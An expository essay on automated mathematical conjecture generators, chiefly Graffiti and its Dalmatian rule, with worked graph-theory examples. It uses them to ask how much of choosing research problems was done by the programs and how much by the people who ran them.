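# What Automated Conjecture Generators Reveal About Automating the Choice of Research Problems

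## What conjecture generators do and what choosing a problem involves

An automated conjecture generator is a computer program that outputs mathematical statements it has not proved, as candidates for people or theorem-proving programs to settle. Researchers have built such programs since the late 1950s. Larson points out in *A Survey of Research in Automated Mathematical Conjecture-Making* that writing a program that produces new statements is trivial. The hard part is deciding which few of them deserve a mathematician's time, so these programs contain rules for discarding most of their output. The question is whether such rules amount to a mechanical version of the judgment mathematicians use to choose what to work on, or whether people supplied that judgment through what they put into the program and what they picked out of its output.

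Most of the evidence comes from four programs. Hao Wang's Program II, which he ran on an IBM 704 in the summer of 1958 and described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), formed statements of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") and kept the provable ones that passed a few rules against triviality. Because it proved everything it kept, it selected theorems rather than generating conjectures, but Wang wrote it to find out whether a machine could choose theorems, not just prove them. Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, built new concepts from elementary ones about sets and used numerical scores of interest to decide what to explore next. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, which he wrote at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s, proposes inequalities, mostly between numerical properties of networks. HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues developed at Edinburgh in the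 late 1990s, starts from little more than the axioms of a field such as group theory, constructs concepts and looks for conjectures that relate them.

### The average-distance conjecture

One of Graffiti's earliest and best-known conjectures is about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them, like the stations and direct links on a railway map. The graph is connected if one can get from any vertex to any other along edges. The distance between two vertices is the smallest number of edges on a route between them, and the average distance, D, is the mean over all pairs. The independence number, α, is the size of the largest set of vertices no two of which are joined by an edge. On the railway map, it is the most stations one could close at once without closing two neighbours. D and α are both invariants, meaning numbers computed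 from a graph that stay the same however one draws it or labels its vertices.

According to DeLaVina's *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, Fajtlowicz announced 18 of Graffiti's conjectures at a combinatorics conference in 1986. The second was that in every connected graph, the average distance between vertices is at most the independence number, which is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. Take four vertices in a row, A–B–C–D. The six pairs lie at distances 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the average is 10/6, or about 1.67. A and C share no edge, and any three of the vertices include two that do, so the independence number is 2 and the inequality holds. In a complete graph, where an edge joins every pair of vertices, both numbers equal 1.

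A conjecture is a statement proposed without a proof. A single connected graph with D larger than α would have refuted this one, but even a million graphs that obeyed it would not have proved it. DeLaViña and Waller (2008) trace the conjecture's history in *Spanning Trees with Many Leaves and Average Distance*. The first published result established only that D < α + 1. Fan Chung then proved the full conjecture in a 1988 paper and showed that D and α are equal only when the graph is complete.

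Graph theorists had a practical reason to want such a result. No known method computes the independence number quickly for every large graph, but Chung's theorem bounds it from below by the average distance, which is easy to compute. Larson notes that such bounds also speed up the standard algorithm for finding α by letting it abandon early the branches of its search that cannot yield a maximum independent set.

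### Six choice points

Langley (1998), in *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, counted five steps at which developers or users can influence a discovery program. He recommended such influence, though earlier writers had criticized it. For conjecture generators, it helps to separate six choices, any of which might have kept the conjecture D ≤ α from reaching Chung if made differently.

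A conjecture generator first needs a vocabulary of concepts. Graffiti could state the conjecture only because it had the concepts of average distance and independence number. A person can supply such concepts, as Fajtlowicz did, or a program can build new ones from old, for instance by composing two functions or narrowing a definition. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh compared what five programs started with. AM had 115 concepts, HR had a handful of axioms, and a plane-geometry program by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues had nothing beyond the terms its designers had chosen for describing diagrams, such as points, lines and the relation of being parallel.

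The program tests its candidates against the objects in the example database. If the database contained only complete graphs, the claim that D always equals α would pass, but adding the four-vertex path would eliminate it. A person may select the examples, or a program may search for counterexamples and store any it finds, as HR does using separate model-finding software.

The target is the quantity or property the program makes conjectures about. Early versions of Graffiti compared the available invariants with one another more or less freely, while recent versions let the user name the invariant that needs bounds. Users could also limit a run to one class of graphs, such as those without triangles. A program can also pick its own target. AM did something close to this by ranking its pending tasks by score and carrying out the top one, although its user could interrupt and direct it to a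 favourite concept.

A filter is a rule that discards candidate statements. It might reject statements that fail on a stored example, follow from statements already in the list, or compare two nearly identical quantities. Graffiti's main filter, the Dalmatian rule, keeps a bound only if it is tighter than every stored bound on at least one stored graph. The division of labour is less clear here than at the earlier points, because a person writes the rule but the program applies it to thousands of statements that nobody sees.

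Someone must then choose which conjectures deserve attention. DeLaVina describes how Fajtlowicz evaluated some of them, gave the program counterexamples, ran it again, and after a few rounds announced some of the remaining conjectures. He explained that he held others back partly because "I can't estimate their value". A program could do some of this work by ranking its conjectures, or by sending each one to a theorem prover and reporting only those it fails to prove.

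The last choice is the standard of success, which strongly affects how the programs are judged. Wang hoped that better rules would lead a machine to theorems people already found interesting, or to many new ones. Lenat judged AM partly by its implications for human psychology. Larson counts only research conjectures, which are new statements whose truth or falsity would bear on questions mathematicians already have. By that standard, Graffiti succeeded and AM produced nothing. AM looks impressive if rediscovery counts, because it arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can also apply a standard if somebody has made it measurable, for example by using citations or the length of a proof.

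### True, non-trivial, interesting, worth the effort

People who praise or dismiss a computer's conjecture may be making any of four judgments, and settling one does not settle the others.

A generator usually cannot establish whether a statement is true. Testing the statement against stored examples shows only that it is plausible. A false statement can still be useful, since Colton and colleagues observe that producing counterexamples is worthwhile, provided the program's own data do not already contain one.

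A statement is non-trivial if no short or routine argument yields it. The inequality α ≤ α + 1 is true of every graph but trivial. A routine argument gives a weaker bound than D ≤ α. Take two vertices as far apart as the graph allows, at distance d, and a shortest route between them. The route has d + 1 vertices, and no edge joins two that are not consecutive, because such an edge would provide a shortcut. Taking every second vertex, starting from one end, therefore gives a set of at least (d + 1)/2 vertices in which no two share an edge. So d ≤ 2α − 1, and since an average cannot exceed the maximum, D ≤ 2α − 1. Graffiti's statement nearly halves that bound when α is large. Proving the stronger bound took substantial work, and twenty years after Chung's paper DeLaViña and Waller still described the known proofs as "rather unwieldy".

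Many true statements take some effort to prove and interest nobody. Mathematicians disagree about what makes a statement interesting. John Conway said a good conjecture "should be outrageous", while G. H. Hardy looked for theorems that connect ideas with many links to the rest of mathematics. A program needs an interestingness criterion, a computable proxy for how much attention a statement or concept deserves. Colton and colleagues found programs using measures of novelty, surprise, complexity and several other properties. They also give a reason to doubt that any such measure can be reliable when a statement first appears. They suggest that Fermat's last theorem might have ended up in the appendix of a number theory textbook if it had been easy to prove. Its difficulty made it famous, and no one could have judged that difficulty from the statement alone.

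Whether a statement is worth trying to settle depends on matters outside it: how long a proof might take, who is free to try, what else they could be doing and what would follow from an answer. For example, Graffiti's conjecture 747, from 1992, states that the average distance of a graph is at most half the number of vertices in its largest bipartite part, meaning a part whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. DeLaViña and Waller report that Fajtlowicz cared about the conjecture because he hoped its proof might lead to a more elegant proof of Chung's theorem. That reason came from the existing literature, which Graffiti had no access to. DeLaViña, Pepper and Waller cite a theorem by Hansen and colleagues that goes further, replacing the largest bipartite part with the largest cycle-free part. Since every cycle-free graph is bipartite, the theorem implies conjecture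 747 as well as Chung's result.

Published papers are an imperfect sign of worth in this sense because, as Larson remarks, a researcher may work on a computer's conjecture only for entertainment, as she would on a crossword puzzle.

### Problem selection and research taste

Problem selection means deciding which questions to spend research effort on. Research taste is the ability to make good choices before the results are known. Anyone can now see that D ≤ α was a good conjecture to work on, but recognizing that in 1986, when it was on a list with 17 others, would have required taste.

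Recent papers on AI define research taste differently. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it more broadly, to include picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the outcomes, but its benchmark measures only the experimental part. The benchmark fixes the problem in advance, lets a model propose experiments for a separate coding agent to run, and compares the computing time the model needs with the time a human expert needs to reach the same score. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. Models have thus overtaken experts at choosing experiments on these tasks, but the benchmark does not test how well they choose problems. According to *IdeaTaste* (2026), this matters because the taste of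 AI systems increasingly shapes which research comes next, and researchers understand it far less well than they understand the systems' ability to carry out research. Conjecture generators offer an older and simpler record, in which it is often clear who made each choice.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, Graffiti's rules determined the choice of problem. Nobody told the program to compare average distance with independence number. It reached the inequality by combining invariants and discarding what its rules rejected. By Larson's count, no version has used more than four main rules of this kind. None of the four is specific to graph theory, and Fajtlowicz's program has also made conjectures in number theory, geometry and chemistry. DeLaVina reports that by 2004 its output had inspired about eighty papers, some by mathematicians as eminent as Paul Erdős and László Lovász.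 If a few general rules can repeatedly produce statements that such people choose to work on, then some part of taste in problems looks mechanical.

The opposing reading is that people had already chosen the problems. Larson attributes Graffiti's success largely to its invariants, many of which mathematicians were already trying to bound, so almost any new inequality between them had a good chance of mattering to someone. He argues that with only new invariants, it is hard to see how the output would have been of any mathematical interest. Larson acknowledges that Fajtlowicz does not accept this explanation.

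Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, make a similar case about scientific discovery programs in general. They call searching for a solution the "easy problem" once somebody has specified the data, the form of an answer and the measure of success, and they call producing that specification the "hard problem". One of their examples is STAHLp, a program that "discovered" oxygen from two statements about mercury. Its designers had picked those two from the many inconsistent observations of eighteenth-century chemistry and written them in a form that already allowed a gas to be an ingredient of a compound. Most chemists in continental Europe before Lavoisier would not have accepted that a gas could be one.

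The two readings predict different results if someone changes one choice point and leaves the others alone. If the rules matter most, a good filter should find worthwhile conjectures even when the invariants are dull, and removing the filter should spoil the output even when the invariants are excellent. If the inputs matter most, dull invariants should yield dull conjectures under any filter. Graffiti's development provides a first piece of evidence that well-chosen invariants are not enough by themselves. Its initial version used invariants that graph theorists cared about and still produced thousands of statements, so many of them trivial that Fajtlowicz called their number the main problem and devoted more than half of the program to deleting them.

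## What a filter can and cannot decide

Wang's Program II produced more statements than anyone could read in 1958, before Graffiti did. It was his test of whether a machine could "select the theorems to be proved". In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, he planned to start with crude rules for excluding trivial statements, look at what got past them, and use that to write better rules.

### Wang's rules against triviality

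Program II began with every formula of six symbols that used only the letters P, Q and R. There are 651 of them, but 362 are copies of the other 289 with the letters renamed. The program took these formulas two at a time and, for each pair A and B, formed the statements "A implies B", "B implies A", "A or B" and "not both A and B". Wang excluded pairs in which both formulas were renamed copies, since other pairs already covered them. He also excluded pairs in which A or B was itself a theorem, because any theorem built from such a pair would be trivial. He let the program join a formula to itself only in the form "not both", because "A implies A" is always true and "A or A" repeats A.

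In one hour the machine formed and tested about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 theorems. Larson translates one of them from Wang's printout: if P, Q and R all hold, then P is equivalent to "P implies R". The theorem is true because both sides of the equivalence hold, but it is hard to see what use a logician would have for it. Wang called the result "disappointing". After a few hours, the printout was so long that he did not try to analyse it, and he picked out no theorem as interesting. A complete run would have taken about 40 hours and formed half a million statements, about 36,000 of them theorems. The choice of subject may partly explain the disappointing result, since Larson finds it hard to imagine any new statement of propositional logic that would interest anyone.

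Wang traced the excess to the way his program built statements. Three letters can be true or false in eight combinations, and a theorem has to be true in all eight. If each outcome were a coin flip, one statement in 256 would be a theorem. But all four of Wang's forms are equivalent to a claim that at least one of two things holds, which fails only when both fail. The chance of truth in each combination is therefore 3/4, and (3/4)⁸ is about 1/10. His rules lowered the proportion only to about 1/14. He suggested one further rule, which would discard any statement obtained from a recorded theorem by replacing part of it with something equivalent. Program II never compared a new theorem with those already on the tape, so it could keep a thousand theorems from which a logician would learn much the same thing.

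### Graffiti's early filters

Fajtlowicz's first filters compared statements with one another. One of them, irin, deleted any inequality that followed from others by chaining, so it dropped a ≤ c given a ≤ b and b ≤ c. Another, cncl, deleted an inequality between sums if some invariant on the left was always smaller than one on the right. Beagle rejected inequalities between closely related quantities, such as α ≤ α + 1. Echo, used when the user asked about a special class of graphs, dropped any statement that also held for a wider class.

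DeLaVina later reran this version of the program and counted what each filter removed. With 19 invariants and 164 graphs, 52 inequalities held on every graph. Irin kept 23, and DeLaVina judged six of these interesting, including the average-distance conjecture. When she added sums of invariants, 4,214 inequalities held. Cncl reduced them to 152 and irin to 115, a cut of 97 per cent. She then set aside the known and trivial ones and sent the remaining 92 to Fajtlowicz, asking which he would have considered announcing in the 1980s. He marked five within half an hour.

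Beagle had a setting for the minimum distance between two concepts. At a distance of 5, it kept ten of irin's 23 conjectures, including four of DeLaVina's six. At 8, it rejected everything. The distances came from a family tree encoded in the names of the invariants, so the filter relied on a person's judgment of which concepts were alike.

In 1990 Fajtlowicz let the program combine invariants through arbitrary algebraic expressions instead of comparing them in a few fixed forms. This version, Forever, had no stopping condition. DeLaVina ran it for about an hour and got 374 conjectures. Fajtlowicz soon abandoned it because it made too many, so he needed a stricter test.

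### The Dalmatian rule

Around 1991, he devised a test called the Dalmatian rule. The user names a target, such as upper bounds for some invariant t. The program then forms expressions from the other invariants and treats each expression u as a candidate bound, t ≤ u.

1. It tests whether the candidate is informative. For each stored object O, it compares u(O) with the smallest value that any stored bound gives for O. The candidate survives only if u(O) < min{u₁(O), …, uᵣ(O)} for at least one object, where u₁, …, uᵣ are the bounds already in the store.
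2. It tests whether the candidate is true of the examples, meaning that t(O) ≤ u(O) for every stored object.
3. If the candidate passes both tests, the program adds it to the store and removes every older bound that is no longer the best on any object. Graffiti moved these to a second list, and if a counterexample later refuted a bound in the store, it reconsidered the bounds on that list first.
4. It stops when, for every stored object, some bound in the store equals t exactly. No further candidate could then be both true of the examples and informative. Graffiti's code calls this condition "Bingo".

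*Automated Conjecturing I* (Larson and Van Cleemput, 2015) describes a newer program that runs the truth test first. The order doesn't change which candidates pass, but testing for informativeness first saves work if the truth test involves many more objects. In one of DeLaVina's demonstrations, the program used about 200 graphs to test whether a bound was informative and about 40,000 more to test whether it was true. She ended that run after about 70 hours. It had not met the stopping condition, because about 60 of the 200 graphs still had no exact bound.

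Fajtlowicz called this idea the Principle of the Strongest Conjecture, which is to make the strongest conjecture to which no counterexample is known. The rule also ensures that the store never holds more bounds than objects, because each bound must be the best on some object and no two can be the sole best on the same one. *Automated conjecturing in mathematics with TxGraffiti* (2024) credits Graffiti as the first program to deal effectively with the excess that Wang could not overcome. TxGraffiti, a current program, still applies the same two tests in its *Dalmatian Acceptance Heuristic*.

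### A worked example

Suppose the target is an upper bound for the independence number, and the database holds four graphs: P₄, a path of four vertices; C₅, a cycle of five vertices; K₁,₄, a star with one central vertex joined to four others; and K₄, the complete graph on four vertices. Let n be the number of vertices. The matching number is the largest number of edges no two of which share a vertex, and the degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there.

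| | P₄ | C₅ | K₁,₄ | K₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number (the target) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| n − 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| n − matching number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of squared degrees, modulo 7 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| n − minimum degree | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The store starts with the bound n − 1. The next candidate, n minus the matching number, is smaller on three of the four graphs and never falls below the target, so the program accepts it. The program then removes the older bound because it is no longer the best on any graph. So far the rule has done what a mathematician would want. The new bound is a theorem because every edge of a matching has at least one end outside any independent set, and these ends are all different.

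The next candidate is a meaningless formula, the remainder when the sum of the squared vertex degrees is divided by 7. For K₄, whose four vertices all have degree 3, the sum is 36 and the remainder is 1. The store's best bound for K₄ was 2, so the candidate is informative. It is also at least as large as the independence number on all four graphs. The program therefore accepts it and also keeps the matching bound, which is still the best on the other three graphs.

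The next candidate is n minus the minimum degree. This is also a theorem, because a vertex in an independent set has all its neighbours outside the set. But the best values in the store are now 2, 3, 4 and 1, and the new bound gives 3, 3, 4 and 1. It happens not to improve on any of the stored values, so the program rejects it even though it is true and sensible.

The program excludes the theorem until someone adds a graph that refutes the accidental remainder bound. The star K₁,₅ refutes it because its squared degrees add up to 30, which leaves a remainder of 2, while its independence number is 5. Once the remainder bound is gone, the program accepts n minus the minimum degree on its next pass, because that bound is informative on K₄.

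The result also depended on the order of the candidates. If n minus the minimum degree had come up first, the program would have accepted it and rejected the remainder bound as uninformative.

Now suppose that the database had contained no stars, only P₄, C₅ and K₄. The program tests the same candidates in the same order, followed by half of n, rounded down, which is 2 for all three graphs. This bound passes the truth test, and it is informative because the best stored bound for C₅ was 3. The matching bound is no longer the best on any graph, so the program removes it, even though it is a theorem. The two remaining bounds, half of n and the remainder, now give the exact independence number of every stored graph, which meets the program's condition for stopping. Both bounds are false. K₁,₄ refutes the first, because its independence number is 4 and half of 5, rounded down, is 2.

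The example is invented, but Graffiti did use remainders. One invariant in DeLaVina's demonstrations was the remainder when the number of vertices is divided by the largest degree in the complement (the graph whose edges are exactly the ones missing from the original). It appears in conjectures she listed from both the old filters and the Dalmatian rule.

Such accidents are less common in practice than the example suggests, because Larson and Van Cleemput's program generates simpler expressions first and a large, varied set of graphs refutes most coincidences. A person can also search for counterexamples, or program a computer to do so. But these protections come from how the program generates candidates and from the examples, and the rule itself would treat the accident and the theorem the same way.

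### What the rule measures

The rule uses only a table of numbers, with a row for each object and a column for each invariant, so it works in many fields. Larson and Van Cleemput applied it to matrices, whole numbers, graphs and positions in the board game Chomp without changing the code. Using only the numbers also means that the rule takes no account of what the invariants mean. If someone relabeled the column for minimum degree as "letters in the name of the graph" without changing the numbers, the rule would make the same decisions.

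The rule therefore measures new information relative to a vocabulary, a set of examples and the bounds already in the store. This is part of what mathematicians want from a conjecture, since a bound that never improves on the known ones is usually not worth proving. But a statement can pass without being true, difficult or useful.

Larson and Van Cleemput's runs show how easily trivial statements pass the filter. The domination number of a graph is the size of the smallest set of vertices such that every other vertex is next to one of them. Their program conjectured that this number is at least 1 divided by the graph's radius (the smallest distance within which some vertex can reach all the others). This is trivial because the domination number is always at least 1, and 1 divided by the radius is at most 1 for any connected graph with more than one vertex. The conjecture passed because it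 gave a better value for some stored graph than the bounds found up to then.

A run on Goldbach's conjecture produced two stranger conjectures about the number of ways to write an even number x as a sum of two primes. The first was that this count is at least 1/d, where d is the number of decimal digits of x. Because the count is a whole number, it is at least 1/d exactly when it is at least 1, so the bound is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture. Larson and Van Cleemput considered it of little use for prediction. The second conjecture was that the count is at least d − 1. This would imply Goldbach's conjecture and held for every even number they tested up to a million, but it depends on writing numbers in base ten. The program had no way to detect that the first conjecture restated a famous problem or that the second relied on a convention of notation. It found no counterexample to the second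 and so added nothing more, and the two researchers removed the digit count from the vocabulary to get different conjectures.

The rule sometimes discards a conjecture that a mathematician would think worth pursuing. When DeLaVina circulated the results of her 70-hour run, on lower bounds for the size of a graph's largest bipartite part, her colleague Bill Waller asked her to include a conjecture that the program had removed because other bounds had overtaken it on every stored graph. The conjecture combined the radius with the size of the largest independent set among the neighbours of a single vertex. Waller went on to prove a slightly weaker version.

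The limit on the number of conjectures also does not always keep the list short. Fajtlowicz told Larson that the Dalmatian rule had solved the problem of too many conjectures, but Larson and Van Cleemput ran into it again when they asked for bounds on the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. Their program kept finding counterexamples and adding them to the database, and each one allowed one more bound. When they stopped the program, it had 200 counterexamples and 71 conjectures, more conjectures than an expert could be expected to consider.

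They solved this with a purpose-built filter. The Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved, is equivalent to the statement that the error never exceeds √x ln x. They therefore kept only the bounds that stayed at or below √x ln x for every whole number from 3 to a million, which left three. A filter can thus select for relevance to a particular question if someone has chosen the question and can express it as an inequality.

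Graffiti's best-known results do not depend on the Dalmatian rule. Larson and Van Cleemput note that the average-distance conjecture and two other celebrated lower bounds for the independence number came from versions that predate the rule. A later program that used the rule found them again. DeLaVina reported in 2004 that most papers on Graffiti's conjectures still concerned those of the 1980s version. A cruder filter could therefore let excellent conjectures through, as long as someone was willing to look for them among the rest. The older filters were not necessarily better, since their conjectures had had more time to attract attention.

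### Adding known theorems

Much of this criticism arises because the rule doesn't take known mathematics into account, and the best reply is to supply some. The mathematician Barry Mazur suggested that Larson and Van Cleemput put known theorems into the program. They did this by placing proven bounds in the store before the run began. A candidate then had to improve on all of those theorems, as well as on the program's own conjectures, for at least one stored object.

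An earlier run shows why this helps. When the researchers asked for upper bounds on the domination number without supplying any theorems, the program conjectured that it is at most the matching number. This bound was exact on all four graphs in the database, so the program stopped. The result was already known and easy to prove. The researchers removed the matching number from the vocabulary by hand and ran the program again, and got two more bounds they knew to be true and one that turned out to be false. If the known bounds had been in the store from the start, the program could not have offered the matching number bound or the two true bounds from the second run.

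The reply is strong when the target and examples are well chosen. If researchers already want better bounds on the chosen invariant, and the examples include objects for which the known theorems give poor values, any true statement the program produces must improve on those theorems for at least one object. Larson and Van Cleemput argue that such a statement is significant in the precise sense that proving it would advance existing theory. It would also count as a research conjecture by Larson's definition, and the program needs no theory of beauty or surprise to produce it.

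In the worked example, the change works as intended. If the store starts with the two theorems, n minus the matching number and n minus the minimum degree, the best values are 2, 3, 4 and 1, and the remainder bound fails because it improves on none of them.

Another bound that holds for these four graphs only by coincidence can still pass the filter. An example is the remainder when the square of the number of edges is divided by 23. The graphs have 3, 5, 4 and 6 edges, which gives 9, 2, 16 and 13. None of these values is below the graph's independence number, and the 2 for C₅ improves on the theorems' 3. The program accepts the bound and stops, because it now has an exact value for every graph. The star K₁,₅ also refutes this bound, since its five edges give a value of 2 but its independence number is 5.

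The method guarantees only that each new bound beats every stored theorem on at least one stored object. This is weaker than Larson and Van Cleemput's claim that it guarantees statements not implied by existing mathematical knowledge, because a bound can pass that test and still follow from a short argument. If the store held only n − 1, the matching bound would pass as new, though its proof takes one sentence. The guarantee also depends on how much of the literature someone has entered. In their experiment on lower bounds for the independence number, they supplied four known bounds, although they counted at least 50 published ones. In *Automated Conjecturing I* (2017), a condensed version of the paper, they said they would add all the known bounds.

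A person still had to choose among the conjectures that experiment produced. The published ones were those that attracted Larson because they were simple or related to known bounds. One stated that, for a certain class of hard graphs, the independence number is at least twice the matching number minus twice the maximum degree. It held for every graph in the class with up to ten vertices, but a counterexample with fourteen was later found. That graph consists of two cycles of seven vertices joined by a single edge. Its matching number is 7 and its maximum degree is 3, so the conjecture requires an independent set of at least 8 vertices, but the largest has 6.

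Better libraries of theorems and faster searches for counterexamples would reduce both problems, but would not enable a program to decide which invariants deserve better bounds. Larson and Van Cleemput write that "there is no external criteria for judging the value of mathematical research", and that the only way to determine it is to ask the people who do and use mathematics. They made that judgment themselves before the run, when they chose the independence number as the target because it matters in theory and practice and because its known lower bounds become less accurate as graphs grow.

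## What people supplied to Graffiti

The target is only one of about a dozen things someone has to choose when running a conjecture generator. DeLaVina described one run in enough detail to show who made nearly every choice. She used Graffiti.pc, a version of Graffiti she wrote for personal computers in 2000 and 2001. It selected its conjectures with the Dalmatian rule.

### The bipartite-number session

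The target was the bipartite number, the number of vertices in a graph's largest induced bipartite subgraph. DeLaVina picked it because Waller was interested in Graffiti's conjecture 747, which relates the bipartite number to average distance. She asked for lower bounds that hold for every connected graph.

| Choice | In this session | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Lower bounds on the bipartite number | DeLaVina, prompted by Waller |
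| Class of graphs | All connected graphs | DeLaVina |
| Vocabulary | Most of a list of 128 invariants | DeLaVina |
| Operators | Nine that act on one number and three that combine two | DeLaVina |
| Graphs for testing whether a bound is informative | About 200 | DeLaVina |
| Further graphs for testing whether it is true | About 40,000 small ones | DeLaVina chose the source; a program by Brendan McKay generated most of them |
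| Minimum touch number | 10 | DeLaVina |
| Forming and testing expressions | About 70 hours of computing | Graffiti.pc |
| Accepting and removing conjectures | 16 on the final list | Graffiti.pc |
| Stopping | About 60 of the 200 graphs still lacked an exact bound | DeLaVina |
| Circulating conjectures | The 16 and two extra ones | DeLaVina, with one at Waller's request |
| Proofs and counterexamples | Several within a few years | DeLaVina, Waller and Ryan Pepper |

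People made every choice before and after the run, and the program did the search, which was far too large to do by hand. The operators included halving, taking a square root, rounding up or down, addition, multiplication and raising one number to the power of another. With 120 invariants, the three operators that combine two numbers give about 29,000 expressions, and applying one more operator to each gives another 260,000.

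The touch number of a bound is the number of stored graphs for which it gives the exact value. DeLaVina's minimum of ten was stricter than the Dalmatian rule, which accepts a bound that improves on the others for a single graph. The stricter test excludes many accidental formulas, but it can also stop a run from finishing, because a bound that is exact for one awkward graph must be exact for at least nine others. This may explain some of the 60 graphs that still had no exact bound.

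The list contained some good bounds, a known theorem and a few strange formulas. One conjecture, which DeLaVina and Waller proved, was that the bipartite number is at least the diameter (the largest distance between two vertices) plus λ − 1, where λ is the size of the largest independent set among the neighbours of a single vertex. Another was that the bipartite number is at least twice the radius. Fajtlowicz had already proved this in 1988, but nobody had given Graffiti.pc the theorem, so the program could not identify the result as already proved.

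One of the strange formulas, the lower bound s^(1−t), is more sensible than it looks. Here t is the number of triangles in the graph, and s is the smallest number of vertices adjacent to at least one end of an edge, taken over all edges. The bound is 1 if the graph has one triangle and less than 1 if it has more, so it is trivial in both cases. If the graph has no triangles, the bound is s, and there is a short proof. No two neighbours of a vertex are adjacent in such a graph, so the neighbours of an edge's two ends form two independent sets, which together make a bipartite part. This argument works for every edge, so it also proves a stronger bound that uses the largest count instead of the smallest.

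Nobody had instructed the program to treat triangle-free graphs separately. It used the exponent to disable the bound for all other graphs, and so in effect selected its own class of graphs. DeLaVina made this possible by allowing exponents and including the number of triangles among the invariants, though nothing in her account suggests that she foresaw the result.

She circulated all 16 conjectures without picking out the best. One of the two additions was the conjecture that the program had removed and Waller had then asked for. The other was a by-product, an inequality between two of the program's own bounds, and she and Waller soon refuted it. In the 1980s, by contrast, Fajtlowicz had judged the output himself before announcing anything.

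### Fajtlowicz's choices in the 1980s

In his first paper on Graffiti, submitted in 1986, Fajtlowicz wrote that the program could compute about 60 invariants. The conjectures he described used only 20 that he had selected, together with the constant 1. The most complicated ones compared one sum of two such quantities with another. Twenty invariants allow about 53,000 such comparisons, while 60 allow about 3.6 million. Choosing 20 therefore removed more than 98 per cent of these candidates before any filter ran, and nobody knows what was among them. The filters made about as large a cut when DeLaVina reran the program with sums of invariants.

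Taste explains only part of this, because the computer's memory also limited the program to about 200 graphs and 200 invariants. However, Fajtlowicz told DeLaVina that he rarely used more than 80 graphs in a session.

Between runs, he usually added counterexamples one at a time, and he told DeLaVina that one can learn a lot this way. A single graph could remove many conjectures, because the 1980s version tended to produce groups of similar ones.

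DeLaVina's reconstruction shows how much work this took. She asked the old version for conjectures about triangle-free graphs and got 132. After looking at some of the first 30, she found nine graphs that refuted at least 13 of them. She added these graphs and got 94 conjectures, many of which still looked false. She kept the 61 that were exact for at least nine stored graphs and had a program test them on about 22,500 small triangle-free graphs. The test refuted 42, using graphs with at most ten vertices. Of the other 19, eight were trivial, two were easy to prove and nine seemed worth listing.

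A computer can therefore do much of the search for counterexamples. In the early 1990s, Tony Brewster, Michael Dinneen and Vance Faber tested more than 200 of Graffiti's conjectures on every graph with up to ten vertices. Fajtlowicz's counterexamples contributed a lot to Graffiti's results, but they are weak evidence that the program depended on his taste, because whether a graph refutes a conjecture is not a matter of opinion.

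Deciding what to announce is a better candidate for taste. Fajtlowicz sent interested mathematicians a list called *Written on the Wall*, whose first 746 conjectures came from the 1980s version of Graffiti. He held others back because he could not estimate their value and did not want to send out too many that were true but trivial. He repeated this explanation in two later papers. By his own account, then, he was good at recognizing trivial conjectures but often could not tell which of the rest mattered.

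DeLaVina's rerun offers a small test of this kind of selection. Fajtlowicz marked five of the 92 conjectures she sent him. She added two more and circulated all seven with the six she had found interesting in an earlier run. Waller found a counterexample to one of the seven almost at once, and he and DeLaVina refuted another within days. Two more were true for simple reasons. Fajtlowicz had already noticed this about one of them, which states that the diameter is at most the independence number plus the radius. This follows because the diameter is at most twice the radius, and the radius is at most the independence number, which was one of Graffiti's earliest conjectures and was later proved by mathematicians. He still recommended the conjecture because he wanted to know for which graphs the two sides are equal, a reason none of Graffiti's filters could have used to keep a trivial inequality.

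Seven conjectures are too few to measure anyone's judgment, and he made these choices quickly, long after the 1980s. But the choices suggest he was picking statements to think about, with little assurance that they were true or difficult.

### Machine-made classes and machine-made graphs

In 1990 and 1991, Fajtlowicz and his students tried to have the program make two of these choices. Until then, a user who wanted conjectures about triangle-free graphs had to define that class. A procedure called Whatever, which followed Forever in 1990, defined its own classes. Whenever it compared two expressions, it identified the stored graphs for which they were equal. If the proportion of such graphs met a set requirement, they became a candidate class. Whatever accepted the class if it differed from those already found, then looked for inequalities that held within it.

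Some of Whatever's results were reasonable. One of its classes was the graphs whose smallest eigenvalue occurs only once (the eigenvalues are numbers computed from the table that records which vertices share an edge). It also conjectured, correctly, that in a bipartite graph the minimum degree is at most the matching number. But it produced even more conjectures than Forever, and Fajtlowicz soon dropped it. He put no conjecture from either procedure in *Written on the Wall*.

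The Whatever procedure failed because it had no adequate filter, and Fajtlowicz devised the Dalmatian rule only afterwards. Its failure therefore doesn't show that a program cannot choose a good class of graphs. DeLaVina mentions a later procedure, Arbolito, that combined the ideas behind Whatever and the Dalmatian rule, but lists no conjectures from it.

The trial with machine-built graphs took place in early 1991. A procedure called Autograph started with a few simple graphs and built others from them using standard operations, such as taking the complement. The team ran the 1980s version of Graffiti on these graphs, then tested the resulting conjectures on a second database, mainly counterexamples collected over the years. They also generated conjectures from the second database and got about the same number.

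Many of the counterexamples to the Autograph conjectures were, in DeLaVina's words, "very special graphs". One was the Petersen graph, a highly symmetrical graph with ten vertices that is a counterexample to many plausible claims in graph theory. Others were critical Ramsey graphs, which are as large as possible without containing certain patterns. Mathematicians knew these graphs from earlier work, and Autograph's operations had not produced them. The collected database therefore supplied the program with known examples of where plausible statements fail.

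This kind of knowledge affects whether conjectures are true more than whether they are interesting. The team did not report which database produced more interesting conjectures. The trial also does not show that people have to supply the examples, because Autograph was one simple method and a program that lists every graph with ten vertices will include the Petersen graph. Davila (2024) reports in *The Optimist* that Graffiti.pc's conjectures did not always improve even when it used millions of graphs, because certain small, special graphs were still missing.

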